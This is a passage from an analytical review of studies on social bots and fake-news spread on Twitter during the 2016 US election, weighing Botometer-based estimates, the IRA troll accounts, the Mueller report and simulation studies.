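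The study's most striking evidence is that 5,702 of the accounts that retweeted that tweet had creation dates from 31 December 2014 to 2 January 2015. If the dates are correct, somebody probably created the accounts in bulk, much as the 2010 operators did on a far smaller scale. However, the article doesn't name the accounts, and the cluster around New Year's Day could be a fault in the data. Boichak and colleagues describe the tweet as a somewhat extreme example, chosen to illustrate their method.

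The paper's overall conclusion is that orchestrated accounts increase the number of retweets but mostly fail to reach new audiences. The American results don't fit this well. Tweets whose retweeters had higher average bot scores got fewer retweets, and the candidates gained more followers while those tweets were circulating. The follower gains may have little to do with bots, because the analysis controlled for how many followers a candidate already had but not for which candidate it was, and Trump was gaining followers unusually fast.

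### Where the counts agree

| | Accounts tested | Test | Share of those accounts | Share of their tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bessi and Ferrara | 50,000 most active | Bot score above 0.5 | 14.4% | 18.5% |
| Kollanyi and colleagues | All 3.7 million | 50 election tweets a day | 0.11% | 17.9% |
| Rizoiu and colleagues | All 1.45 million | Bot score above 0.6 | 1.2% | Not given |
| Badawy and colleagues | 34,160 who retweeted Russian trolls | Bot score above 0.5 | 6.2% | 8% |

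The similarity between the 18.5% and 17.9% is probably a coincidence, because the two figures refer to very different accounts. The 4,160 accounts in the Oxford data averaged more than 800 tweets each in nine days, while Bessi and Ferrara's 400,000 would have averaged fewer than ten in five weeks. Even the 7,183 they actually identified averaged only about 11 tweets a day, so most would have fallen far short of the Oxford rule.

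The studies agree better about which side had more automation:

| | Pro-Trump to pro-Clinton, bots only | Pro-Trump to pro-Clinton, everyone | Bot rate on Trump's side relative to Clinton's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bessi and Ferrara (accounts) | 3.2 | 2.4 | 1.3 times |
| Kollanyi and colleagues (tweets) | 4.9 | 2.9 | 1.7 times |
| Rizoiu and colleagues (accounts) | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.3 times |

Other data show a similar pattern. Badawy and colleagues labelled about 5% of liberal accounts and 6% of conservative accounts as bots. *Characterizing the 2016 Russian IRA Influence Campaign* (2018) reports 5% and 11%, using a different collection of 13 million posts.

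Accounts that looked automated were probably somewhat more common among Trump's supporters than Clinton's, although by much less than ratios such as 5:1 suggest. This doesn't show that more of them were bots. The Oxford rule counts heavy tweeters as automated, and heavy tweeting can also raise an account's bot score, so the same pattern would appear if Trump's human supporters tweeted more than Clinton's.

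Gallwitz and Kreil would ignore any claim about the number of bots without a list of the accounts. That seems too strict for the 20 busiest accounts in the Oxford data, since 1,300 tweets a day is good evidence of automation by itself. It is reasonable for the estimate of 400,000 bots, because nobody could list accounts that were never tested.

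## Bots and the spread of fake-news links in 2016

Between mid-May 2016 and the end of March 2017, Twitter users posted 13.6 million tweets linking to articles on 120 low-credibility websites. Shao and colleagues, who collected the tweets, argued in Nature Communications in November 2018 that social bots had played a disproportionate role in spreading these articles. Their claim concerns the bots' effect on the articles' spread as well as how much the bots posted.

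There is good evidence that a small number of accounts posted a large share of the links. It is less certain that these accounts were bots, and much less certain that they caused other people to share the articles.

### What the 13.6 million tweets cover

The researchers belong to the Indiana University group that developed Truthy and Botometer. They collected the tweets with Hoaxy, another of the group's programs, which tracks links to a fixed list of sites. These tweets made up well under 1% of Twitter's traffic, so the company's free service delivered all of them instead of a sample, except during a brief interruption in October 2016.

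For comparison, the researchers collected 1.1 million tweets with links to 15,053 articles by fact-checking organisations. Each fact-check averaged about 75 tweets, against 35 for each low-credibility article. Most articles of both kinds went almost unnoticed, and a few spread very widely. One low-credibility article that spread widely was an invented story that Clinton's campaign chairman practised occult rituals. It appeared four days before the election, and users shared it in more than 30,000 tweets.

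Almost five of the ten and a half months came after the election. The list of sites started with 71, and the researchers added the other 49 in mid-December 2016, among them Breitbart, The Blaze and Occupy Democrats. The absence of Breitbart leaves a large gap in the data from before the election. Bovet and Makse (2019), in *Influence of fake news in Twitter during the 2016 US presidential election*, found 1.8 million tweets with links to Breitbart between June and election day, counting only tweets that named a candidate.

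The study's totals don't measure what circulated before the vote. Of its main analyses, only the one that removes accounts from the retweet network is limited to the months before the election.

The list also includes satirical sites such as The Onion, because readers sometimes mistake viral satire for real news. Excluding The Onion did not change the results for the most popular articles.

### The 6%, the 31% and the 33%

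Shao and colleagues drew a random sample of 1,000 accounts that had shared at least one of the links. Of these, 85 had disappeared or become private. Botometer gave 54 of the remaining 915 a score above 0.5, which is the 6% that people quote from the study. Those 54 accounts posted 3,587 of the sample's 11,656 tweets with low-credibility links, or 31%, but only 4 of its 598 tweets with links to fact-checks.

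The 31% therefore refers to 54 accounts, not all 13.6 million tweets. These accounts averaged 66 tweets each, compared with 9 for the other accounts in the sample. Because so few accounts posted so much, a few mistakes about the busiest ones could change the percentage greatly.

The researchers then looked at super-spreaders, the 1,000 accounts that had posted the most links. Botometer could score 961 of them and labelled 33% of those as bots, more than five times the rate in the random sample.

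Super-spreaders were more likely to be bots than ordinary sharers were, but Botometer labelled two thirds of the super-spreaders as human. Shao and colleagues write that relatively few accounts were responsible for much of the traffic and that "these accounts are likely bots", but the result doesn't support the second claim.

Botometer flagged 33% of the super-spreaders but only 6% of the random sample, so its false positive rate for ordinary sharers can't have been much above 6%. The same rate among super-spreaders would explain less than a fifth of the flagged accounts. Most of the flagged super-spreaders could be mislabelled people only if Botometer made many more mistakes about super-spreaders than about everyone else.

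Botometer might do worse on heavy sharers if it counts frequent tweeting as a sign of automation. Shao and colleagues tested this on 11,190 accounts that Botometer had scored and found practically no correlation between bot score and number of tweets (−0.007). This is good evidence that frequent tweeting alone doesn't raise an account's score. It doesn't show how Botometer scores someone who spends all day retweeting political links, since few of the accounts in the test can have been like that. Finding out would require examining the flagged super-spreaders one by one, and the researchers report no such check.

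Some of Shao and colleagues' evidence doesn't depend on Botometer. A person normally shares an article once, but some accounts posted the same article hundreds or even thousands of times. Software is by far the most likely explanation, though the researchers don't say how many accounts did this.

Shao and colleagues observed that none of the ten accounts that most actively retweeted articles at the centre of the network identified itself as a bot. They take this as an example of how deceptive such bots are, but it is also what one would expect if the accounts belonged to people.

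### The first few seconds

To see when bots became involved, Shao and colleagues examined the 1,000 most viral articles and a sample of 60,000 accounts that had shared them. They tracked each article for an hour after its first tweet. Accounts with high bot scores were most common in the first few seconds.

The researchers "conjecture" that this early activity put the articles in front of many people and so made them more likely to go viral, but there is a simpler explanation for the activity. Hardly anyone can find an article and tweet it within seconds of the first tweet, but a program that watches a website can post each new article as soon as it appears. Such programs would be among the first to tweet everything the site published, including articles that nobody went on to read.

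Comparing viral articles with unsuccessful ones from the same sites could help tell these explanations apart. If early bots helped, the viral articles should have had more of them. Shao and colleagues looked at timing only for the viral articles, so they showed that bots came early but not that this made a difference. Comparing the two groups could still mislead, since an operator might promote the stories that already looked most likely to succeed.

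The researchers also found evidence of amplification when they compared articles of different popularity. Articles with more bot tweets had more human tweets, and the human count rose faster than the bot count. They conclude that bot activity "tends to trigger" a disproportionate amount of human sharing. For fact-checks, the two counts rose in proportion.

Suppose that one article gets 10 tweets from bots and 20 from people, while another gets 100 from bots and 600 from people. The second article has ten times as many bot tweets and thirty times as many human tweets. The bots may have set off the extra human tweets, but people may also have liked the second story much more, and software that copies popular tweets may have followed them. The bots' share of the tweets is also smaller for the second article, a seventh rather than a third, which sounds much less like evidence of their power.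 Shao and colleagues likewise found that bots posted a smaller share of the tweets about the most viral articles.

Later writers have left out this caution. *Bots and Misinformation Spread on Social Media* (2021), a review written with Covid-19 in mind, cites Shao and colleagues and says that bots share new articles almost immediately, which helps the articles go viral. It also says that Shao and colleagues found more bots among the top sharers of low-credibility content than among the top sharers of fact-checks, but they compared the top sharers with a random sample of accounts that shared the same kind of content.

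### Removing accounts from the retweet network

People did most of the retweeting, and Shao and colleagues report that they retweeted likely bots "almost as much as" they retweeted other people. The researchers infer that people did not discriminate between the two. Another possibility, as with Bessi and Ferrara's similar result, is that some of the accounts classified as bots were run by people.

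A more ambitious test asked how much of the spread depended on bots. The researchers built a network of 227,363 accounts from retweets posted between 16 May and 7 November 2016. They then deleted accounts one at a time, along with every retweet those accounts had sent or received, and measured how many retweets and how many different articles remained. They repeated this with the accounts in different orders:

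- **By influence**, starting with the accounts that others retweeted most. This reduced the spread fastest.
- **By bot score**, starting with the accounts most likely to be bots. This was the second-best way to reduce the number of articles, and it also worked well against the total number of retweets once about 10% of the accounts were gone.
- **By activity**, starting with the accounts that retweeted others most. This was less effective at reducing the number of articles.

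Shao and colleagues conclude that bots were critical to the network and that removing a small percentage of accounts would virtually eliminate the links. But to remove 10% of the network, they had to delete about 22,700 accounts. Only 6% of accounts in the random sample had a Botometer score above 0.5. If bots were as rare in the network, many of the deleted accounts were ones that Botometer would label as human.

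The test also assumes that no one who retweeted a link from a deleted account would have shared it otherwise. Some of these people would surely have come across the article elsewhere, especially if it was popular.

The result for influence is easier to interpret. Botometer rated the accounts whose removal did the most damage to the network as unlikely to be bots. The researchers report this plainly, although it fits poorly with their paper's emphasis on the importance of bots.

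#### Who the influential accounts were

Bovet and Makse ranked spreaders of fake news by how often others retweeted them and whether the accounts around them were widely retweeted too. The five most influential, in order, were @PrisonPlanet, @RealAlexJones, @zerohedge, @DRUDGE_REPORT and @realDonaldTrump. Alex Jones is a well-known broadcaster, and the last account was the candidate's own.

Accounts further down the list are harder to identify. Of the top 25 spreaders of fake-news links, 7 were verified by Twitter, 16 were unverified and 2 no longer existed. Twitter had verified 24 of the top 25 spreaders of links to centrist news sites. Some of the unverified accounts spreading fake-news links openly belonged to websites. Others had the name and photograph of an ordinary person, and Bovet and Makse couldn't tell whether these were real people, bots or false identities.

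The study looked closely at one account, @Patriotic_Folks, which had retweeted fake-news links from 1,232 different users, more than any other account in the data. Its owner was supposedly a young woman called Annabelle Trump, but her photograph came from a western-wear shop's catalogue. Most of the account's tweets were sent from Twitter's ordinary website, which suggests that a person was typing them. If so, it was a troll account, and a search for automation might well have missed it. It was also less influential than its activity suggests, since only about 350 users had retweeted it.

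Bovet and Makse also asked whether the leading fake-news spreaders led Trump's supporters or followed them. They divided more than five months into 15-minute intervals and tested whether an unusual rise in one group's tweeting helped to predict a later rise in another's. Trump supporters' activity helped to predict that of the top 100 fake-news spreaders, while the effect in the other direction was less than a tenth as large. For centrist and left-leaning news, tweeting tended to rise first among the top spreaders, who were mostly journalists.

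This is only weak evidence of cause, as the researchers acknowledge, because something outside Twitter could have prompted both groups, such as a television report that reached one sooner. It also concerns the volume of tweets, not how any particular article spread. But it fits poorly with the idea that a few accounts launched fake stories and everyone else followed.

### Swing states

If bots were meant to influence the result, their operators had a reason to concentrate on states where the race was close. In their earlier draft, Shao and colleagues tested whether bots claimed to live in swing states so that voters there would take them for neighbours. The main text of the published article omits this test.

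Accounts that scored above 0.5 and gave a US state as their location posted 793,909 tweets with low-credibility links between August and October 2016. The researchers compared the number from each state with the state's share of overall Twitter traffic. Montana, Maine and Wisconsin had more than expected, but the activity was not concentrated in swing states. It was slightly higher where forecasters expected a wide margin (a rank correlation of 0.29).

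The test found no sign that bot operators used false locations to target swing states, but it can't show whether they reached voters there in some other way. An account's stated location doesn't show where its followers live, so a bot that claimed to be in Montana could have had most of its readers in Ohio.

### Did bots favour false news over true news?

*The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018) seems to contradict Shao and colleagues' conclusion. The researchers studied tweets from 2006 to 2017 about stories that six fact-checking organisations had investigated. Their data consisted of about 126,000 cascades, each an original tweet and its chain of retweets. Twitter funded the research and supplied the data.

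Vosoughi and colleagues found that false stories spread further and faster than true ones, and were 70% more likely to be retweeted even after they allowed for differences between the accounts that posted them. To test whether bots were responsible, they ran their analysis with and without the accounts that BotOrNot identified as bots. The bots sped up true and false news by roughly the same amount, and false news still spread further without them. The results held when the researchers used a second bot detector and when they removed every cascade that a bot had started. They concluded that people, not bots, were the reason false news spread more than true news.

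In the Mother Jones article *Twitter Users Spread Fake News Farther and Faster Than the Truth* (2018), Deb Roy said he was somewhat surprised that bots had not played "a starring role", while Filippo Menczer, one of Shao's co-authors, warned against underestimating them.

The two results are compatible because they are about different questions. Suppose bots increase every story's audience by 20%. A false story that would have reached 1,000 people now reaches 1,200, and a true one that would have reached 500 now reaches 600. The bots added 200 people to the false story's audience, but they don't explain why it reached twice as many people as the true one.

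In their published paper, Shao and colleagues give two reasons why their work adds to earlier research. The first is that Vosoughi and colleagues studied only fact-checked stories, while nobody checks most of what low-credibility sites publish. This is a fair point. Vosoughi and colleagues had tried to address it by having students check another 13,240 cascades that the fact-checkers had not covered, and false stories again spread further. But they don't report what bots did in that second sample.

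The other reason is that Vosoughi and colleagues did not consider how bots can spread an article by resharing links that people posted first. This objection seems only partly right, because removing all the bots from the data should also remove their retweets. It would not remove retweets by people who noticed another person's tweet because of a bot. That effect may be important, but Shao and colleagues couldn't measure it either, since in their data too, every retweet is attributed to the original author.

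### Automation in ordinary news

We can call the bots' role disproportionate only if we know how much bots contribute to the spread of other kinds of news. Shao and colleagues compared low-credibility articles mainly with fact-checks, which are an unusual kind of article. They say a preliminary analysis found less bot support for mainstream media, but the question needs further study.

Bovet and Makse's data allows a broader comparison. They identified 30.7 million tweets with links to news sites, of which 10% went to sites that publish fake news or conspiracy theories and another 15% to extremely biased sites. As a rough test of automation, they checked which program had sent each tweet. Most people used Twitter's own website or apps, so they treated tweets from any other program as possibly automated:

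| Type of site | Share of tweets from unofficial programs | Tweets per account, unofficial programs only | Tweets per account, all programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news | 19% | 80 | 14.6 |
| Extremely biased, right | 9% | 37 | 13.5 |
| Right | 11% | 25 | 9.7 |
| Centre | 20% | 27 | 6.1 |
| Left-leaning | 14% | 19 | 5.9 |

Unofficial programs sent about the same share of the tweets linking to fake news as of those linking to centrist news, but fewer accounts used them to post fake-news links. These accounts sent 80 such tweets each, three times as many as the accounts that used unofficial programs to post links to centrist news. Bovet and Makse see this as a sign of "an abnormal presence of bots".

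It may be, but accounts that shared fake news were busier in general. Across all the programs used to tweet, they sent 2.4 times as many tweets as accounts that shared centrist news. So most of the gap between the two groups' automated accounts also exists between the groups as a whole.

The test is crude and can overcount or undercount social bots. CNN used an unofficial program to manage its main account, which was openly CNN's, so a large share of tweets from unofficial programs doesn't imply a large number of social bots. The test would also miss a bot that worked through Twitter's own website.

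The 31% looks even less remarkable beside Pew Research Center's estimate, cited in *Disinformation, 'Fake News' and Influence Campaigns on Twitter* (Hindman and Barash, 2018), that bots posted two thirds of all Twitter links to popular websites. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Pew used a lower cut-off than Shao and colleagues and included many websites that had nothing to do with news. Still, it is hard to call 31% disproportionate without a figure for mainstream news from the same method.

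### The Knight Foundation report

In a report commissioned by the Knight Foundation, Hindman and Barash make the strongest claim about bots. They state that most of the accounts in their maps that spread fake news were probably bots or partly automated.

The researchers used a list of more than 600 sites, longer than the other teams' lists, and found 6.6 million tweets linking to them in the 30 days before the election. These tweets came from 454,832 accounts, of which 73,296 had posted such links at least ten times. There were about 13% as many links to the fake-news sites as to a comparison group of national news organisations. The ten most popular fake-news sites received 65% of the fake-news links.

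The claim about bots comes from a map of 12,032 accounts that had repeatedly posted fake-news links in March and April 2017, four months or more after the election. Hindman and Barash ran a detector called Tweetbotornot on the map's 100 most-followed accounts and on 300 others chosen at random. The average estimated probability of being a bot was 33% for the most-followed accounts and 63% for the randomly chosen ones.

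The report's summary treats these probabilities as shares of accounts, as if 63% of the accounts were bots. Knight Foundation's *Seven ways misinformation spread during the 2016 election* does the same, saying that more than 60% of a random sample "show evidence of automated activity". This is correct only if the detector's probabilities are accurate for accounts of this kind, so that about 63 of every 100 accounts with a 63% probability are bots. The detector's developer reported 93% accuracy in his own tests, but Botometer also did well in its developers' tests and much worse in other tests. Hindman and Barash don't describe checking any of the 400 accounts by hand.

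The summary also says the true share may have exceeded 70%, because Twitter had since suspended about 15% of the accounts in the map. That estimate is too high even by the report's own numbers. If all the suspended accounts and 63% of the rest were bots, the total would be 69%. Using the main text's figure of 11% for suspended accounts, it would be 67%.

Hindman and Barash have better evidence of automation in individual cases. In late October 2016, hundreds of the accounts in their map tweeted the hashtag #NoDAPL, a slogan against an oil pipeline in North Dakota, in unison every six hours for more than a week. Software was clearly involved, even without a bot detector to confirm it. The hashtag had little to do with fake news, but the accounts had all repeatedly posted links to fake-news sites.

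The Real Strategy, a conspiracy site, received more than 700,000 links in the month before the election, the second-highest number in the study and over a tenth of the total. Many of them seem to have come from a network of bots. The site's operator may have rented the network, since the bots later tweeted about other subjects. After Twitter and Reddit took action against the site, the number of links to it fell to 1,534 in the 2017 sample.

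This is probably the clearest sign that bots could produce a large share of the links to a single site. The number of links may not reflect influence, though, because nobody knows how many people saw those 700,000 tweets. Shao and colleagues' results don't cover the site because it wasn't among the 120 they followed.

### Are heavy sharers usually automated?

Since a few accounts posted so many of the links, it matters whether people or programs ran them. The evidence above comes mostly from bot detectors. Baribi-Bartov and colleagues instead built a panel by matching the names and locations on Twitter accounts to voter registration records, which gave them good reason to think that each account belonged to a real person. They used the panel to study supersharers, the few voters who posted most of the fake news that the panel shared in 2020.

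"They literally sit in front of their computers and press retweet," co-author Briony Swire-Thompson says in *X/Twitter*, a report on the study by the German news site Heise. Older people, women and registered Republicans were overrepresented in the group. The group's tweets reached 5.2% of the registered voters on Twitter, so its audience extended beyond its own members.

The study can't show how common bots were among all heavy sharers, because matching accounts to registered voters excludes almost all bots. An account with an invented name would rarely match a voter in the right place. Bots may also have been more common in 2016 than in 2020, by which time Twitter had removed many of them.

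The most relevant estimate for 2016 is still from Shao and colleagues' data, in which Botometer labelled 33% of super-spreaders as bots. Even at face value, this means that most super-spreaders were human, and the real share of bots was probably lower. In *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?*, only 4% of the flagged accounts that had spread fake news turned out to be automated. Those accounts were French-speaking and from a later period, so it would be wrong to apply the same error rate to Shao and colleagues' data, but nothing comparable exists for the American accounts.

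Hindman and Barash found that more than 90 of the 100 accounts that had most actively spread fake news before the election were still active in spring 2018. They blame Twitter for failing to remove obvious spammers. Twitter may have been negligent, but the accounts may also have survived because many of them belonged to real people rather than bots.

Later data from Twitter suggests that accounts sharing unreliable links are only slightly more bot-like than others. *One Year of COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation on Twitter* (2023) reports a median daily bot score of 0.25 for tweets with links to low-credibility sites and 0.22 for all tweets about the vaccines. The difference was statistically significant, but both scores are low.

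Some heavy sharers were people who automated part of their posting, such as Daniel Sobieski, the retired man in Chicago who let software repeat his posts. A detector might label him a bot, while a match with voter records might identify him as a person, and both would be partly right. If many of the super-spreaders of 2016 worked as he did, suspending them would have reduced the number of fake-news links but also silenced real voters.

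## Bots that addressed influential accounts

A bot with few followers could still reach a large audience if it mentioned a famous person who then retweeted its message. The accounts that attacked Chris Coons in 2010 mentioned popular users, while those that attacked Martha Coakley wrote to anyone already tweeting about the race.

Shao and colleagues argue that bots also addressed influential accounts to spread links to low-credibility sources in 2016 and 2017. They have reasonable evidence that accounts with high bot scores tended to address popular users, but much less evidence that doing so helped spread the links.

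### Whom the accounts mentioned

The researchers took tweets that mentioned or replied to a user and linked to any of the 1,000 most widely shared low-credibility articles. They sorted the accounts that posted these tweets into three groups by bot score and compared how many followers the mentioned users had. They left out mentions of the form "via @name", which usually only credit a source.

All three groups tended to mention popular people, but the accounts with the highest bot scores mentioned users with more followers. This was true of the median as well as the average, so a few mentions of celebrities with millions of followers can't explain the difference.

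The researchers repeated the test with a stricter list of 65 sites, each of which at least three organisations or experts had called unreliable. A sample of 20,000 accounts yielded 33,112 pairs in which one account mentioned another. Excluding "via" mentions was an important choice because it removed 13,817 of these pairs, or 42%. The other 19,295 pairs showed a similar pattern.

The groups come from ranking the accounts, so even the top group may contain many accounts run by people. Botometer also uses the popularity of the users an account retweets, so its scores may already partly reflect an interest in famous people.

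The purpose of the mentions is also uncertain. Shao and colleagues suggest that operators wanted influential users to see an article, believe that it was popular and share it. But many of the articles were about Trump or Clinton, and someone tweeting about Trump may write @realDonaldTrump instead of his name. Others, like Daniel Sobieski, did want Trump's attention but wrote their own posts. Reading a sample of the tweets would help separate appeals for attention from passing references, but Shao and colleagues don't report that they did this.

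### The 19 tweets to Donald Trump

The study's best-known example is an account that mentioned @realDonaldTrump in 19 tweets, all linking to the same false article on Alex Jones's website Infowars. The headline was "Report: three million votes in presidential election cast by illegal aliens". Users shared the article more than 18,000 times, and Twitter later suspended the account.

Infowars published the article on 14 November 2016, six days after the election. The 19 tweets therefore can't have affected anyone's vote, although people often cite the study as evidence about the campaign. The article's date appears only in the paper's supplement.

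The wider test has the same problem because it covers articles from the whole study period, which ran until the end of March 2017, and Shao and colleagues don't report separate results for the months before the election.

The example also does not fit the paper's explanation well. Several seemingly unconnected accounts might convince someone that a story is spreading, but 19 messages from one account look more like pestering. Trump was also receiving far more mentions than anyone could read.

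### How often the targets responded

To show that the tactic worked, a study would have to count how often the mentioned users passed the links on. Shao and colleagues were well placed to do this because they had almost every tweet that linked to the articles. They report how often people in general retweeted likely bots, but not how often the influential targets did.

Some broader figures suggest that bots received few responses. *A new sociology of humans and machines* (2024), a review of research on how people and automated systems interact, gives a breakdown of interactions on Twitter:

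| From | To | Share of interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 76% |
| Bot | Human | 19% |
| Human | Bot | 3% |
| Bot | Bot | 2% |

Bots approached humans about six times as often as humans approached bots. This ratio covers people in general, and famous people probably respond to strangers even less. The review states that Twitter bots "significantly influence" elections, a much stronger claim than the ratio can support.

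Having bots address influential accounts takes little effort and can be worthwhile even if few of those accounts respond, because one retweet by a candidate could reach more people than thousands of bot tweets. Individual successes are therefore worth looking for as well as average response rates.

### Prominent people who shared Russian posts

The best-documented successes involve Russia's Internet Research Agency (IRA). They appear in the 2019 report by Robert Mueller, the special counsel who investigated Russian interference in the 2016 election.

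The IRA sought out influential people. Its manual told employees to "pay special attention to working with public opinion influencers" and to try to contact them personally. The manual counted it as a success if such a person "simply shares your material".

By that standard, the IRA succeeded many times. People affiliated with Trump's campaign promoted dozens of its tweets and other posts. The account they shared most often in Mueller's examples was @TEN_GOP, which, as CNN (2019) explains, looked as if it belonged to the Republican party of Tennessee. Mueller's examples from the last weeks of the campaign include these:

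| Date in 2016 | Who shared it | IRA account | Subject of the tweet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 October | Eric Trump | @TEN_GOP | Clinton avoiding questions about voter fraud |
| 26 October | Donald Trump Jr. | @TEN_GOP | Names changed on Indiana's voter rolls |
| 2 November | Donald Trump Jr. | @TEN_GOP | Ineligible postal votes in Florida |
| 6 November | Kellyanne Conway | @TEN_GOP | Clinton's handling of classified information |
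| 7 November | Michael Flynn | @TEN_GOP | A prediction that Trump would win |
| 7 November | Donald Trump Jr. | @Pamela_Moore13 | Criticism of Democrats in Detroit |
| 8 November | Donald Trump Jr. | @TEN_GOP | A Trump supporter who died before he could vote |

Unlike the 19 tweets about illegal votes, these messages came before or on election day. But IRA employees ran @TEN_GOP and @Pamela_Moore13 by hand, as troll accounts, so the messages are not examples of successful bots. The IRA had a separate network of automated accounts for amplifying content. That network may have made some of these tweets look more popular, but Mueller's report doesn't establish this.

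It is also unclear whether mentions helped these accounts get prominent people's attention. @Pamela_Moore13 had 70,000 followers, so prominent conservatives could have seen its tweets without being mentioned in them. The tweet that Flynn shared mentioned the accounts of Trump and his running mate, Mike Pence, but not Flynn's. These cases show that a convincing false identity could attract important people's attention, not that an obscure account could do so by messaging them.

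In another case, the IRA approached the campaign directly. In August 2016, its employees posed as American activists and emailed people on Trump's campaign to ask for help with rallies in Florida. Trump's Facebook account then posted about the rally in Miami. An IRA employee wrote to an American activist, "Mr. Trump posted about our event in Miami! This is great!" The emails may have led to the post, but again people, not bots, sent them. Mueller's team found no evidence that any campaign official knew the requests came from foreigners.

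IRA tweets also reached large audiences through journalists. American news outlets quoted them as the opinions of ordinary people, as the Washington Post did in a January 2016 article about the Republican candidate Ted Cruz.

A response from a prominent person is not always an endorsement. Mueller's report lists Michael McFaul, a former US ambassador to Russia, among the well-known people who retweeted or responded to IRA accounts. He had replied to one of them, @Jenn_Abrams, in April 2016. When the report came out, CNN quoted him objecting that he had not been "influenced" by "these Russian bots" and had been "trying to refute them". McFaul called the accounts bots, but IRA employees ran @Jenn_Abrams by hand.

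Some other well-known examples came too late to affect the 2016 election. The television host Sean Hannity retweeted @Pamela_Moore13 in June 2017, and Trump's account replied to a backup account for @TEN_GOP that September.

### Bots and verified accounts in France and Catalonia

If bots often got influential people to repeat their messages, the bots should have received many retweets. *Bots are less central than verified accounts during contentious political events* (González-Bailón and De Domenico, 2021) tested how prominent bots were among about 880,000 Twitter users during the Yellow Vests protests in France in late 2018, and among about 630,000 during the Catalan independence referendum of October 2017.

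The researchers used bot-detection software and Twitter's verification badges to divide the accounts into three categories. Verified accounts that behaved like bots were mostly news organisations, journalists and public figures, and they called these "media". They counted unverified accounts that behaved like bots as bots, and all other accounts as human.

Media accounts made up less than 1% of users but received far more retweets than chance would predict. They remained much more central than other accounts after the researchers controlled for each account's number of followers, accounts followed and retweets of others. Bots retweeted other accounts unusually often but were only slightly more central than humans.

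The software labelled about 40% of the accounts as unverified bots, a much higher share than any of the main estimates for the 2016 election, so many of the accounts it labelled as bots were probably people. This mislabelling could explain why the "bots" and "humans" received such similar attention, but not why verified accounts received so much more than either.

The researchers also measured reciprocity, or how often two accounts retweeted each other or mentioned each other. It was rare and occurred mainly among humans. They conclude that if bots were trying to start exchanges with other users, the strategy failed. This finding is relevant to targeting but doesn't test it directly. An operator who mentions a celebrity hopes for a retweet, but the study counted retweets and mentions separately, so a mention answered with a retweet would not count as reciprocity.

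Bots could also have had an effect without being central. The researchers did not test whether bots hijacked hashtags or manipulated the ranking of posts, according to *Twitter Bots May Not Be as Influential as You Think*, the Annenberg School for Communication's statement about the study. Fast-moving protests, in which people turn to news outlets for updates, may also differ from a long election campaign. Still, the main result agrees with Shao and colleagues' finding that the most influential spreaders of low-credibility links in the American data were unlikely to be bots.

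### Simulations of targeting

Researchers can't ethically release bots into an election to study their effects, so some have used simulations instead. In *Quantifying the vulnerabilities of the online public square to adversarial manipulation tactics*, Truong, Lou and colleagues (2024) started with a real network of 10,006 Twitter accounts from June 2017. All of them had shared political news, including at least one link to a low-quality source. They then added about 500 fake accounts, which could represent bots, trolls or cyborgs.

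At each step of the simulation, an account is equally likely to post a new message or reshare one of the 15 latest messages in its feed. The chance that a real user picks a given message to reshare is proportional to the product of its appeal, the number of times the user's friends have shared it, and a factor that shrinks as the message ages. For example, a message with an appeal of 0.2 that friends have shared three times is as likely to be picked as an equally recent one with an appeal of 0.6 that they have shared once.

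Each message also has a quality between 0 and 1, which doesn't affect whether people share it. Fake accounts post only messages of zero quality. The researchers measured harm as the drop in the average quality of messages in real users' feeds.

Gaining followers did the most damage. When each real user had a 10% chance of following each fake account, average quality fell to less than half its normal level. At that rate, the average user would follow about 50 fake accounts and 180 real ones, which is a very successful infiltration.

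The researchers then made each user's chance of following the fake accounts proportional to that user's own number of followers, so popular users were more likely to follow them. Each fake account kept the same number of real followers on average, according to a draft of the paper by Truong and colleagues. Surprisingly, favoring popular users did less harm than choosing followers at random. The bad messages piled up in popular users' feeds, where they competed with one another for limited space, and most other users saw fewer of them.

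Addressing famous people could still have made sense for a bot operator in 2016. The model contains no mentions, so "targeting" an influential user means getting that user to follow a fake account, which is much harder than mentioning them in a tweet. The model also measures the average quality of everything in circulation, whereas a political operator may want to spread one story. Truong and colleagues say that targeting backfires only if the aim is to reach the whole community, and that attackers with limited resources need further study.

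The advantage of random targeting also appeared only when the fake accounts had many real followers. *Manipulating the Online Marketplace of Ideas* (Lou, Flammini and Menczer, 2019) used an earlier version of the model and is more informative about bots that few people follow. In networks of 1,000 simulated accounts, targeting popular users did slightly more harm than random targeting when people followed no more than about 1% of the bots. The difference was clearest when only a quarter of posts were new and the rest were reshares. When three quarters were new, which Lou and colleagues considered more realistic, the choice of targets made little difference.

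## Who ran the accounts

Outside researchers could see an account's name, its followers, and the text and time of each tweet. Only Twitter could see the records that identify the account's owner, such as the phone number and email address behind it and the internet addresses used to log in.

In 2010, researchers traced likely operators through the websites the bots promoted. They could not do this for a bot that only retweeted a candidate in 2016. Badawy and colleagues write that it was often impossible to determine who was behind these operations, and that the possible culprits include governments, parties, companies and well-resourced individuals. A researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute says in Fox News' *Twitter executive 'troubled' by reports platform was misused* that outsiders could learn whether accounts were Russian only if Facebook and Twitter told them.

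Twitter admitted in September 2017 that coordination between accounts run by people was "much trickier" to identify than automation, and that mistakes in identifying it were more likely to silence legitimate users (Fortune, 2017).

### Twitter's figures

Sean Edgett, Twitter's acting general counsel, testified to a Senate subcommittee on 31 October 2017. The company had looked for two groups of accounts: automated ones with some link to Russia that had tweeted about the election, and ones that belonged to the Internet Research Agency (IRA). The search for election tweets covered 1 September to 15 November 2016, as Edgett (2018), in *Sean Edgett’s Answers to Questions for the Record*, explains, so it included the week after the vote. Twitter (2018) raised both totals in January:

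| | October 2017 | January 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Automated accounts linked to Russia | 36,746 | 50,258 |
| IRA accounts | 2,752 | 3,814 |

Jack Dorsey, then Twitter's chief executive, told the Senate Intelligence Committee in September 2018 that the 50,258 automated accounts linked to Russia had posted 2.12 million election tweets, about 1% of the total. That is an average of 42 each in eleven weeks, or roughly one every two days, so most of these accounts can't have been tweeting about the election constantly.

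The automated accounts favoured Trump. By Twitter's count, they retweeted him almost 470,000 times, about 4% of all the retweets he received in the period, and Clinton fewer than 50,000 times.

Journalists soon confused the two groups. BetaNews' *Twitter admits that 670,000 people interacted with Russian propaganda bots* describes the 3,814 IRA accounts as "bot accounts", although people ran many of them. The 670,000 were Americans Twitter was notifying because they had followed or interacted with IRA accounts. Gizmodo wrongly connected those people to the 50,000 automated accounts.

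### What "Russian-linked" means

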